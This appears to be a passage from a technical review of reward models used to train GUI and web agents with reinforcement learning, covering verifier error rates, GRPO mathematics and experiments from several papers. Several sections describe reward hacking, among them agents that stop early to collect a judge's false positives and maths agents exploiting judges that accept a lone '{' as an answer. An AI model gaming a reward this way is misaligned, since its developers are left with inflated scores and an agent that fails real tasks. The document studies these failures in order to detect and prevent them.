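With error rates of 20% each way, the expected reward is $0.2 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the success rate. A method that succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.44 on average, and one that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.56. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.12, but the better method still earns more as long as the two error rates, $a$ and $b$, sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the reward carries no information, and if they sum to more than 1, the method that fails more often earns more.

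Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. They write $J$ for the slope $1-a-b$. In their model, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + Jp,$$

where $q$ is the expected reward and the denominator is the reward's standard deviation. The table applies this formula to error rates of 20% each way. The last two rows use the success rates of WebRL's smaller Llama agent before and after its reinforcement learning.

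| True success rate | Positive verdicts that are false | Advantage gap, perfect verdicts | Advantage gap, 20% errors each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 4.59 | 1.43 |
| 20.6% | 49% | 2.47 | 1.28 |
| 42.4% | 25% | 2.02 | 1.21 |

The same errors remove about 70% of the learning signal when the agent succeeds 5% of the time and about 40% when it succeeds 42.4% of the time. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when $J$ is 0.5. Their formula gives that figure for an agent that succeeds about half the time, but at a 10% success rate, with equal false positive and false negative rates, it gives about three times as many steps.

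Filtered behaviour cloning also works despite errors of this kind. At a success rate of 20.6%, only about half of the attempts that the agent imitates are successes, but that is still a much higher share than among all its attempts. Selection multiplies the odds of success by $(1-b)/a$, here 4. An agent that reproduced the accepted attempts exactly would succeed 51% of the time after one round, 81% after two and 94% after three. Real training doesn't follow these figures exactly, but the success rate still rises.

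To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that errors change how fast the model learns but not the final result. This conclusion assumes that training is unlimited and that all failures are equally likely to pass the verifier.

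### When stopping early pays better than the task

Suppose that an agent succeeds 40% of the time when it works through a task, and that the reward model judges these attempts with error rates of 20% each way. Honest work then earns 0.44. The agent could also open a plausible page and stop, which completes the task only 5% of the time. If the reward model accepts 60% of those failures, stopping early earns

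$$0.6 + (1 - 0.6 - 0.2) \times 0.05 = 0.61.$$

Training will therefore favour the early stop, although it succeeds one eighth as often. Suppose the agent stops early in 2% of its attempts at first and in all of them by the end:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that stop early | 2% | 100% |
| Average reward | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Reward model's false positive rate | 21% | 60% |
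| True success rate | 39% | 5% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Testing the reward model beforehand would not have helped much, because the early stops were so rare that they added only one percentage point to its false positive rate. The model's overall $J$ was 0.59 at the start, which looks safe by the theory above.

Stopping early becomes the better choice once the reward model accepts more than 42% of such failures. That rate is realistic for near-misses, since OS-Shepherd accepted 42% of the failures in OSReward's hard subset.

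Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises an agent's reward without a matching improvement in its performance on the task, or even while making that performance worse.

### Reward hacking in robots, image questions and maths

The clearest experiments of 2026 come from outside web and GUI work. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained simulated robot arms using Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, to judge videos of the attempts. When the task was to fit a nut onto a peg, the average reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often reported success when the arm had only picked up the object. GUI judges make a similar mistake when they accept a product in the shopping cart as a purchase.

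Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe ones. One of their rewards, which they call "outcome-only", was a rule that scored the form of the response without checking the outcome, and it strongly favoured refusals. As this reward rose, a two-billion-parameter model's answers got worse. A much larger model compared them with the answers from before reinforcement learning and rated them 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale. A 32-billion-parameter model exploited the rule less often, but 55% of its answers were worse than before. A reward that also compared answers with a reference improved average quality at every model size. The experiment shows that a larger agent doesn't make up for a bad reward, but the "outcome-only" reward was much cruder than a typical ORM.

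Work on maths problems gives a more precise account of which flaw an agent finds. Some language-model judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model with GRPO against seven such judges. Before each run, they calculated a score for each of 14 flaws:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the agent produces it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

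The agent learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. A judge with 97.9% accuracy led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, led to exploitation in one.

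The untrained agent produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Web agents probably don't need such added examples. In the audit by Gan and colleagues, about 30 of GPT-5.5's 102 failures looked finished at first glance. If an agent already makes such attempts and is trained with a judge that often accepts them, its exposure would be high from the start. Nobody has yet tested whether the formula predicts what happens on websites.

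Exploitation in the maths experiment occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a false positive a larger advantage when most attempts in its group fail, and in this experiment that advantage was about 2.6 times as high on hard problems as on easy ones. Training a GUI agent with GRPO on a curriculum that keeps giving it tasks it has just failed could therefore increase the risk of exploitation.

### A weak judge choosing GPT-4o's actions

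Kim and colleagues offer related evidence for web agents, from search instead of training. At each step, the agent proposed five actions, a judge scored them, and the agent executed the highest-scoring one. The table shows success rates on the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks.

| Judge of the five actions | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, no search | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without a checklist | 15.8% | Not reported |
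| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.6% | 39.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-4o completed 44 tasks instead of 52. Choosing the highest-scored of five actions favours those that the judge overrates, and a weak judge overrates many. In a separate test on WebArena, GPT-4o-mini with a checklist ranked the expert's action first at every step in at most 15% of tasks, while the larger Web-Shepherd model did so in 85%.

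The eight-task drop could be due to chance, since the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, assuming the runs are independent. The 13-task drop for GPT-4o-mini without a checklist is somewhat stronger evidence. Because the judge scored single steps, neither result shows how an agent would change after training on wrong verdicts about whole attempts.

SEAgent, described earlier, reports the closest training result for GUI agents. Its agent got worse after imitating attempts selected by a general model and improved after imitating attempts selected by the World State Model.

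### How much error can learning tolerate?

WebRL trained its agent with a reward model that was about 80% accurate, and the agent's score on independent checkers roughly doubled, so an agent can improve despite some wrong verdicts. Experiments with code allow a more controlled test, because researchers can run the programs and then corrupt the results by a known amount.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. With correct rewards, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Reward error rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one point, and an error rate of 30% lowered it by two. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

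Those errors were unusually harmless, however, because each one reversed the results of all the attempts at a problem together. GRPO then gives every attempt exactly the opposite of its correct advantage, and with 20% errors, the four correct groups out of five outweigh the reversed one. An outcome reward model can also misjudge one attempt and judge the next correctly, which changes the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues also tested this kind of error, at a rate of 10%. The table gives each model's best score.

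| Errors added at a rate of 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All attempts at a problem together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Single attempts | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on single attempts lowered performance by nearly 4 points, more than the 2-point drop in the first experiment at an error rate of 30%. Most of these results come from only one or two training runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. All the errors were redrawn each time the model saw a problem, so it had no persistent mistake to exploit.

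When Plesner and colleagues used language models as judges, the mistakes did persist. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. These were single runs, and the two judges evaluated different programs as training went on, so the comparison can't show that precision alone made the difference.

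Developers of large GUI agents have trained them on model verdicts despite the risk of error. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a GUI agent that serves as its own outcome reward model for tasks that span 690 websites and have neither checkers nor reference answers. The model scores each attempt from the full text history and the last five screenshots. Its developers annotated data and trained the model on single judgments with reinforcement learning, so that its rewards would be "accurate, consistent, and robust". This aim isn't evidence of how much error the agent can tolerate.

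Using one model as both agent and judge could also make its mistakes harder to correct. A model that doesn't notice an unsaved file while editing may also overlook it when judging. Developers sometimes add format rewards and length penalties to discourage attempts that end too early or never end. These adjustments address the early stop in the example above, but they can't distinguish an attempt that reaches the wrong page from an equally long one that reaches the right page.

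### Do better verdicts train better agents?

Xiong and colleagues used GRPO to train MAI-UI-8B, a phone agent, on the MobileWorld benchmark, changing only the judge that supplied the rewards. With their own judge, AdaptRubric, the agent's success rate rose by 4.23 points. The last column below converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks, assuming the benchmark's total of 117.

| Source of rewards | Judge's accuracy on OGRBench | Agent's success rate | Tasks completed |
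|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before this training) | – | 19.7% | 23 |
| OS-Themis | 78.7% | 22.2% | 26 |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 22.2% | 26 |
| DigiRL | 78.7% | 23.1% | 27 |
| AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 23.9% | 28 |

The agent scored higher after training with each of the four judges, but the total gain with AdaptRubric was only five tasks, which is within the sampling error. The starting score also comes from a different paper. Results with different judges differ by only one or two tasks, and their order doesn't follow the judges' accuracy. DigiRL's judge is nearly 5 points less accurate than ZeroGUI's, but the agent trained with it completed one more task. AdaptRubric also had an advantage because half of the attempts used to write its rubrics came from MobileWorld. The experiment therefore can't show whether better verdicts produce a better agent.

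The same paper has a clearer result for choosing among finished attempts. The researchers collected ten attempts at each of 113 AndroidWorld tasks and had each judge read up to seven in order, stopping at the first one it accepted. In another test, the judges scored eight attempts and kept the best. The gains below are in percentage points over a random choice. The recall figures and $J$ follow from the published accuracy, F1 score and false positive rate.

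| Judge | False positive rate | Recall | $J = 1-a-b$ | Gain, first accepted | Gain, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptRubric | 11.2% | 87% | 0.76 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| ZeroGUI | 15.4% | 88% | 0.73 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| DigiRL | 22.7% | 84% | 0.61 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| OS-Themis | 10.8% | 63% | 0.52 | 2.2 | 8.0 |

The gains follow $J$ almost exactly. OS-Themis had the lowest false positive rate but missed so many successes that it was the least useful in the first test. $J$ should be most informative here because the attempts already existed, so no agent could adapt to a judge's weaknesses.

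VAGEN judged more accurately than ProRe, and training on its rewards also produced a better agent. Together with the SEAgent result, this makes it likely that much more accurate verdicts improve the trained agent. None of these experiments shows how much one more percentage point of accuracy would help.

### Stricter judges

The easiest fix is to require the reward model to be more confident before accepting an attempt. Suppose this lowers the false positive rate from 20% to 5% and raises the false negative rate from 20% to 40%. At a success rate of 20.6%, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes then rises from 51% to 76%, and the advantage gap in GRPO rises from 1.28 to 1.49, even though the slope $J$ falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

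The comparison reverses for a strong agent. At a success rate of 80%, the gap falls from 1.29 to 1.10, because most wrong verdicts are successes that the reward model rejected. Rad and colleagues also find that false negatives slow the last stage of learning. The remaining failure rate falls with the square of training time if the verifier accepts every success, but only in proportion to time if it rejects some. A developer could therefore start with a strict threshold and relax it as the agent improves, provided the reward model has no flaw the agent can exploit.

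A strict threshold removes the incentive to stop early only if it rejects the plausible failures that stopping early produces. With the error rates above, honest work earns an expected reward of $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.27$, so stopping early earns more if the reward model accepts more than 27% of those failures. If the model scores these failures highly, raising the threshold mainly rejects honest successes and can make the problem worse.

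Strictness worked well for the robots. Gumbsch and colleagues made their judge stricter by rewriting its instructions. A second model proposed new wording, and they kept it if it improved the following score on clips from a few demonstrations:

$$(1-a) + 0.01\,(1-b).$$

Avoiding false positives counted 100 times as much as recognising successes. On a can-moving task, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero and recall fell from 100% to 68.8%, and the robot trained with the stricter judge did much better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the new instructions raised the success rate by 20 points after about 100 attempts, to roughly the level reached with correct rewards.

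The zero false positive rate was measured on the same clips that guided the rewriting, so the judge will have made some mistakes on new attempts. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers had to repeat the search from several starting points to avoid instructions that produce such a judge. Like an overly strict judge, requiring several judges to agree leaves the agent with fewer successes to learn from.

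### Retraining on the current agent's attempts

Retraining the reward model on new data can correct a specific mistake, whereas a threshold applies to all attempts alike. In the early-stop example, the false positive rate would rise from 21% in the original test to 60% in a test after the agent's training. If developers label some of the agent's recent attempts and retrain the reward model on them, it can learn that attempts with this early stop succeed only 5% of the time. It would then reject them, as long as its input contains enough evidence to distinguish them from real successes.

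The labels must come from somewhere other than the reward model, such as people or tasks with checkers. They can also show when retraining is necessary. If the judged success rate rises and the checked success rate doesn't, the agent has probably found a weakness in the reward model. Yao and colleagues suggest a more specific warning sign, which is that failures are more common among the cases where training raised the reward than in the whole sample. This was true in several of their settings, which means training had created new failures and rewarded them.

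Rejecting one known flaw may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that did this. In two of them, the rule rejected the flaw that the judge accepted most often, but this didn't change which flaw the agent exploited first. In the other two, the rule rejected the flaw that the agent had exploited, and the agent found another after a delay of only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other. Later in some runs, a flaw with a low initial exposure replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often. Developers would need to repeat the measurement during training, since both the agent's behavior and the reward model's error rates change.

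### Training the agent and the verifier together

*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* (ICML 2026) builds this updating into its method by alternating between training the agent (the generator) and training a verifier. The verifier learns to prefer the action from a trusted demonstration over actions the current agent proposes at the same point in the task. The agent then trains on the verifier's scores. Because the alternatives come from the current agent, the verifier continually trains on the agent's latest mistakes. This should reduce the tendency of language-model judges to favour fluent, model-written behaviour.

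The verifier scores individual steps, and the method uses the lowest score, or a smoothed version of it, as the reward for the whole attempt. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 but the minimum is 0.1. An agent that gets every earlier step right but stops without submitting a form would get a low reward if the verifier gives the stop a low score.

The minimum also makes false negatives more common in long attempts. If the verifier wrongly gives a low score to 2% of good steps, independently of one another, it will reject

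$$1 - 0.98^{20} = 33\%$$

of perfect twenty-step attempts. It would also penalise an agent that clicks the wrong link, goes back and completes the task. Treating the demonstrated action as the right one adds a further risk, because the agent's alternative may be an equally good route, a problem that Kim and colleagues had to filter for in their own data.

The paper reports the highest precision so far on AgentRewardBench for its verifier, and competitive results for its seven-billion-parameter agent on ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and Mind2Web. The ScreenSpot benchmarks test whether a model can locate the right element on a screenshot, and Mind2Web compares a model's actions with recorded demonstrations. An agent can do well on all three and still stop one click short of finishing a real task, so these results don't establish that co-training prevents reward hacking.

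## How can a reward model be built where no curated tasks exist?

One task described in *WebGym* requires an agent to find an upcoming piano concert in the United States or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. The agent must report the pianist's name, the competition year and prize, a video of the final-round performance, and the concert's date, city, venue and web page. There may be no such concert this month, in which case no agent could succeed. Nobody has written a checker, and a reference answer would be out of date once the concert was over. If the task included buying a ticket, each further attempt would buy another one, because researchers can't reset a ticket seller's website. A team that built a reward model for such tasks would also have no labelled attempts for measuring the model's errors.

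WebRL avoided most of these difficulties by staying on WebArena's self-hosted sites, where more than a thousand training tasks already had checkers. Most GUI environments offer only a small set of test tasks. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) say in *ZeroGUI* that this lack of curated training tasks makes outcome reward models hard to train.

### An iPhone experiment with 132 tasks

A small project can write its own tasks without writing checkers for them. In 2024, iPhone agents had no benchmark or public training data, so Pan and colleagues wrote 132 tasks for the phone's built-in apps and set aside 52 for testing. CogAgent, a vision-language model trained mainly on web and Android demonstrations, made 737 attempts at the other 80. A prompted judge, which combined the team's captioning model with Mixtral, rated each step as completing the task, making progress or doing neither. The team then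 trained CogAgent to imitate only the steps the judge had rated as helpful.

With the judge filtering its training steps, CogAgent completed 14 of the 52 test tasks, up from 8, a relative improvement of 75%. Filtering explains only part of this gain, because CogAgent reached 11 when it imitated all its own steps. The three-task difference between filtered and unfiltered training could easily be chance. A repeat of the experiment on Android, with a different agent, 560 training tasks and 96 test tasks, gave a clearer result. Averaged over three training runs, the agent completed 26 tasks with filtering and 18.9 without, compared with 15 before training.

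The judge scored steps, so this is only indirect evidence for outcome reward models, but it shows that an agent can learn on a platform with no checkers if someone writes a few hundred instructions.

### Generated tasks and a general model as judge

Yang and colleagues replaced human task writers with GPT-4o. They gave it a screenshot of the starting state and some example tasks, and it proposed ten new desktop tasks or five new phone tasks at a time. Asking for several at once made the tasks more varied. GPT-4o wrote more than 4,000 desktop tasks, and the team used 725 of them.

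Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, judged the attempts. The researchers tested it with different inputs, measured its errors on attempts they had labelled by hand, and trained an agent with each version of the judge. The last column shows each agent's success rate on OSWorld tasks in three everyday programs.

| What the judge receives | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
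| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, read four times, with unanimous acceptance required | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

For every 100 real successes, the judge that read the agent's text accepted 75, along with 94 failures. The unanimous version accepted 51 successes and 32 failures. The agent did best with rewards from the unanimous version, even though that version missed almost half of the real successes. Few GUI experiments change only the judge, so this is useful evidence that false positives do more damage than false negatives. However, the gap between the best and worst agents is only 3.2 points.

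In the full experiment, practice on generated tasks alone raised the success rate of UI-TARS-7B on OSWorld from 17.7% to 18.2%, which is within the variation between runs. The rate reached 20.2% after a second stage in which the agent practised on the test tasks themselves, with verdicts from the judge.

This small gain is the net result of two larger, opposite changes. OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design, which the agent should recognise and report as impossible. Practice on generated tasks raised the success rate on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 14.7%. The published figures imply that the success rate on the impossible tasks fell from about 90% to 58%, because the agent too often treated them as possible, and then recovered to 70% after the second stage.

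### How infeasible tasks get through

ZeroGUI handles impossible tasks in three ways. First, it prompts GPT-4o to propose only tasks achievable from the current screen. Second, it has GPT-4o write some impossible tasks on purpose, for which the correct response is "FAIL". Including these raised the agent's success rate on impossible tasks in the three everyday programs from 22.1% to 41.3%. Third, the training algorithm discards any task on which all 64 attempts received the same verdict.

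The last rule looks like a complete solution, since no attempt at an impossible task can succeed. But it works only if the judge rejects every one of the 64 attempts. Suppose that the judge has a false positive rate of 5% and that its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of the 64 is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} = 96\%.$$

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 47%. The task then stays in training, and the single accepted attempt receives a very large GRPO advantage:

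$$\frac{1 - 1/64}{\sqrt{(1/64)(63/64)}} = \sqrt{63} \approx 7.9.$$

An undetected impossible task can therefore do more harm than an ordinary one, because all the agent can learn from it is how to fool the judge. Smaller groups reduce the risk. With eight attempts and a 5% false positive rate, the rule keeps the task 34% of the time, and a lone false positive has an advantage of 2.6. The rule also discards feasible tasks that the agent can't yet do.

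Impossible tasks do less harm in filtered behaviour cloning, which trains the agent only on attempts that a judge accepts. Such a task wastes computing time, but it affects the agent only if the judge wrongly accepts an attempt, and that attempt gets no extra weight for being rare. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Yifei Zhou, Qianlan Yang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train agents on live websites. Claude 3 Sonnet proposed tasks from only the name of a well-known site, or from ten screenshots of people using a less familiar one. The same model judged each attempt from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer.

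A seven-billion-parameter agent improved from 18.0% to 24.6% on 208 WebArena tasks scored with checkers. The researchers had rewritten 100 of these tasks because the originals were too hard for open models. The agent still reached 23.1% when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the training tasks and judged the attempts. Qwen2-VL-7B itself could complete only 7.5% of the test tasks, so it was evidently better at recognising when a task was finished than at finishing it.

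A feasible task can also become infeasible when its website changes. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and the PAE team had to drop the 86 that used Google Flights and Booking for this reason. Keeping up with such changes by hand is impractical at the scale of *InSTA* (2025), which has 146,441 tasks, about one for each of its 146,348 websites.

A successful attempt is the strongest evidence that a task is feasible. To build its set of recorded websites, *Weblica* kept an InSTA task only if a Qwen agent had completed it on the recorded copy, which left 15,600 tasks. This filter removes impossible tasks only as reliably as success is judged. It also removes tasks that were too hard for the agent, so the collection is biased towards tasks that agents can already do.

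### A rubric for every task

*WebGym* gathered tasks from ten existing sets and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each one. About 98% of the starting tasks came from InSTA and PAE, so models had also written most of the tasks. The final training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites.

A rubric is a grouped list of facts. The rubric for the concert task has nine: two about when and where the concert is, three about the pianist and four about the event's details. The judge first picks out the screenshots that might contain evidence, then checks each fact against them and the agent's answer. The attempt earns a reward only if every fact passes this check.

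GPT-4o can also create easier tasks by leaving out one or two groups, which turns the concert task into five smaller ones with three to seven facts each. An agent that never completes the full task may complete one of these and learn from it. The smaller tasks are well defined if the original was. However, GPT-4o writes the rubrics without trying the tasks, so an original may be impossible, and leaving out groups can't repair it.

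On 80 attempts with human labels, rubrics raised the precision of all three judge models that the team tested. GPT-4o's precision rose the most and its recall fell, partly because some rubrics were too strict. The rule that every fact must be present contributes to this. If a judge overlooks 3% of the facts that are really there, independently of one another, it rejects 6% of perfect attempts at a two-fact task and

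$$1 - 0.97^9 = 24\%$$

of perfect attempts at a nine-fact task. The agent then gets the least reward for success on the tasks it most needs to practise. *WebGym* accepts this trade because it considers false positives more harmful over long attempts, which fits ZeroGUI's results.

### Distilling GPT-4.1 into an 8B judge

Rubrics make a judge stricter, but the judge in *WebGym* is still a proprietary model, and every verdict costs money. *OpenWebRL* (June 2026) replaces it with an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on 12,500 varied attempts.

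A typical training run needs 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545 with GPT-4.1. At the same price per verdict, labelling the 12,500 attempts would cost around $158. Even after adding the cost of training and running the smaller model, distillation could pay for itself within one or two runs.

The tasks came from *WebGym*. The team removed tasks that overlapped with its test benchmarks, tasks on obscure or unstable websites, subtasks split off from larger tasks, and near-duplicates. This left about 2,200 of the original 292,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. The agent, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, first imitated 412 demonstrations by a much larger Qwen model. All three benchmarks in the table use live websites.

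| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Imitation, then RL with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with the distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost identical, but they combine a loss of 5.2 points on WebVoyager with a gain of 4.7 on DeepShop. DeepShop has only 150 tasks, so its difference could easily be due to chance. The WebVoyager difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The distilled judge was clearly good enough to produce most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, but it may have been slightly worse than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of task.

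With a third judge, an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B without distillation, the agent's reward rose above the level in the other runs, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web ended up much lower. This is a direct case of reward hacking in a web agent, and the judge was the same size as the distilled one. The small Qwen judge in the PAE experiment caused no such collapse. The two experiments differ in the agent, the tasks and the learning algorithm, so the reason for the different outcomes is unclear. One likely factor is that GRPO gives extra weight to rare false positives, while filtered behaviour cloning doesn't.

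The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 further attempts, collected at different stages of training. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that GPT-4.1 accepted between 59% and 70% of these attempts, so a judge that accepted every attempt would have agreed with it on at most 70%. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so the agreement rate gives a wide range for the distilled judge's error rate, which only human labels could narrow. For example, if GPT-4.1 were wrong on 12% of the attempts (an invented figure), the distilled judge could be wrong on anything from about 2%, if every disagreement corrected a GPT-4.1 mistake, to about 22%, if every disagreement was a new mistake.

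Attempts on the live web can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Of 100 failed attempts that the team analysed, 51 failed because of access or environment problems, such as a site blocking the browser, and 9 because of the task's definition or the judge. Even when a reward model judges such an attempt correctly, it returns 0, and the agent may learn to avoid a sensible action. *Weblica*'s judge can return a third verdict, "website failure", and the developers discard the attempts that receive it.

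### Websites that come with checkers

Researchers can build their own sites instead of building a reward model for sites they can't control. In *CUA-Gym*, Bowen Wang, Dunjie Lu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create each task together with its starting state and checker. This produced 32,112 finished sets according to the paper, or 32,122 according to the CUA-Gym project page. The sets cover 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications that coding agents also wrote.

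Each web application can report its complete internal state, load a new one and reset itself. The same mail program can therefore start with an empty inbox for one task and a backlog of urgent messages for another. To build a task, the system goes through these steps:

1. A model writes an instruction and lists the files, messages or records that the task requires.
2. A coding agent called the Generator produces two copies of the environment, one in its starting state and one with the task completed.
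3. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It sees the instruction and both copies, but not the Generator's code.
4. A third agent runs the checker on both copies and sends the work back until the checker tells them apart and the other conditions for agreement hold.
5. Several model votes remove tasks that are unclear, inconsistent or easy to cheat on. A strong agent then attempts the rest, which confirms that they can be solved and that the reward follows success.

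The third step separates the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a checker that repeats its own procedure. If it completed a spreadsheet task with a formula, for example, its checker might require that formula and reject correct values that someone typed in.

PAE had already tried model-written checkers in 2024, and they failed. Claude 3 Sonnet often invented the web address that the agent was supposed to reach, which made most tasks impossible to learn. It had no finished example to test its checkers on, so nothing exposed the mistake. CUA-Gym uses a checker only after it has accepted a finished example of the task. Coding models had also improved a great deal by the time CUA-Gym was built.

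However, a checker can pass this test and still accept many near-misses, because the starting state is the easiest failure to reject. For a task with three edits, a checker might verify only two of them and still tell the two copies apart. The attempts in the last step may reveal some of these faults, but Bowen Wang and colleagues acknowledge that loose checks can remain.

Reinforcement learning on about 10,900 of these tasks, after a round of imitation learning, raised the success rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a revised edition of OSWorld from 54.5% to 62.1%, and that of a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains were smaller on WebArena, whose sites were not among the 94 imitations. The first model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the second from 54.0% to 56.0%. If the team ran all 812 tasks, each of these WebArena gains has a standard error of about 2.5 points,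 so neither is firmly established. The largest models were also each trained only once.

The same paper argues that more data can't replace the gains from a wide range of applications. In its experiment, moving from 10 to 80 applications with 3,000 demonstrations helped modestly, and doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 on the 80 applications helped much more. The experiment didn't include 6,000 demonstrations on 10 applications, so it can't show whether more data could replace the wider range.

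CUA-Gym used its checkers only to train agents, but they could also label agents' attempts at its tasks to train a reward model. That model could learn from 110 applications instead of WebRL's five websites. Work on such environments continues with *RecreationWorld* (2026), which has a benchmark on five platforms in which agents combine interface actions with code.

### What the copies leave out

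*Weblica* makes two kinds of offline website. The first kind replays responses recorded from all the traffic between a browser and a real site. Parts of each request, such as timestamps and session codes, differ on every visit, so the system identifies which parts to ignore when looking up a response. The second kind is written from scratch by Claude Code, with at least ten tasks per website. The training set has 2,560 of these synthetic environments and more than 44,000 tasks.

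Neither kind comes with checkers, so the GPT-4o judge mentioned earlier assesses the attempts against criteria for each task. *Weblica* therefore solves the problems of changing content and resetting sites, but leaves open how to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

Each method gives up some realism:

- A recorded site never changes, and it can respond only in ways that the recording covers. An agent that searches for something unexpected may find nothing.
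- *Weblica*'s synthetic sites have no server behind them. They store a shopping cart in the browser, but they can't process an order or show one user what another has done.
- CUA-Gym's applications leave out logins, connections to other services, slow networks, rate limits and rare server errors.

Conditions such as blocked pages and half-loaded forms cause much of the trouble on live sites, as OpenWebRL's failed attempts show. A reward model trained only on copies of sites would have few examples of these conditions to learn from and might misjudge them later.

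Agents carry over much of what they learn on synthetic sites to new sites. Training on synthetic sites raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate from 56.9% to 70.6% on unseen synthetic sites, and from 24.8% to 35.6% on average across three live benchmarks. Compared with training on recorded sites, it gave a higher score on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%) and a slightly lower one on the shopping benchmark DeepShop. Faithful copies of real pages were apparently no more useful for training than invented pages with more working functions.

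### Sites and apps absent from training

A reward model for uncurated tasks will constantly have to judge tasks on websites that were not in its training data. The best evidence on agents comes from *WebGym*, which tested its agent on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website and none from a site used in training. The rise from 26.2% to 42.9% mentioned earlier was measured on these tasks, on which GPT-4o scored 27.1%.

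Yifei Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 tasks on 85 live websites. Their smaller agent improved from 9.1% to 16.3% and their larger one from 16.1% to 21.4%. However, before reinforcement learning, both agents had imitated demonstrations from 85 live websites outside the two main benchmarks. If these were the same 85, the sites were new only to the reinforcement learning stage.

Such results don't show that a reward model transfers equally well. On live sites, a model usually has to score the agent's test attempts too, and if it accepts the same kinds of failure as the training judge, those failures will be counted as progress. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the PAE agents both during training and on WebVoyager. People checked 200 of the WebVoyager attempts per agent, and the success rates they found differed from Claude's by only 1.7 points on average, so the progress was real. They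 didn't check attempts on the 85 other sites.

In the direct tests of reward models described earlier, the benefit of training carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks with OS-Shepherd, but not reliably with the World State Model. A developer therefore has to measure whether it carries over to a new site.

### How many human labels are enough?

The projects in this section checked their judges in quite different ways:

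| Project | Attempts compared | Source of the reference labels | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* | 200 per agent | People | 8.6% disagreement |
| *ZeroGUI* | Not reported | People | 61.5% precision, 51.1% recall |
| *WebGym* | 80 | People | Higher precision with rubrics |
| *Weblica* | Not reported | People | 88% agreement |
| *OpenWebRL* | 500 | GPT-4.1 | 89.8% agreement |

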